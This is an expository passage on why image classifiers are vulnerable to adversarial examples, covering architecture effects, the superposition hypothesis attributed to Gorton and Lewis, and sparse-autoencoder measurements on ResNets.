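Architecture also affects robustness. On Food-30 at 400 pixels a side, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50 on adversarial examples raised the mean squared change needed to fool it 33-fold, or about sixfold in distance. After the same kind of training, the change needed to fool the ResNet-50 was 17 to 43 times as large as for three other architectures. All these networks classified the same images, so the concentration of the data can't explain the differences between them unless their error rates differed greatly.

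Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, identify a cause inside the network: superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions that stand for different features then overlap, so an attacker can change one feature by slightly changing many others. For example, if 100 features share 20 dimensions evenly, a small change spread over all of them can move one feature √5 (about 2.2) times as far as a change of the same size to that feature alone.

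In one study, researchers trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When most features were usually zero, the networks used more superposition and were generally easier to attack. Training on adversarial examples reduced both superposition and vulnerability to attack. But the trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the way features overlap may also matter.

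Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet photographs. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the ResNet's internal activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoder was more accurate for the more robust ResNets, which suggests that these networks use less superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to reduce superposition directly in a ResNet, so they couldn't test whether doing so would make it more robust.
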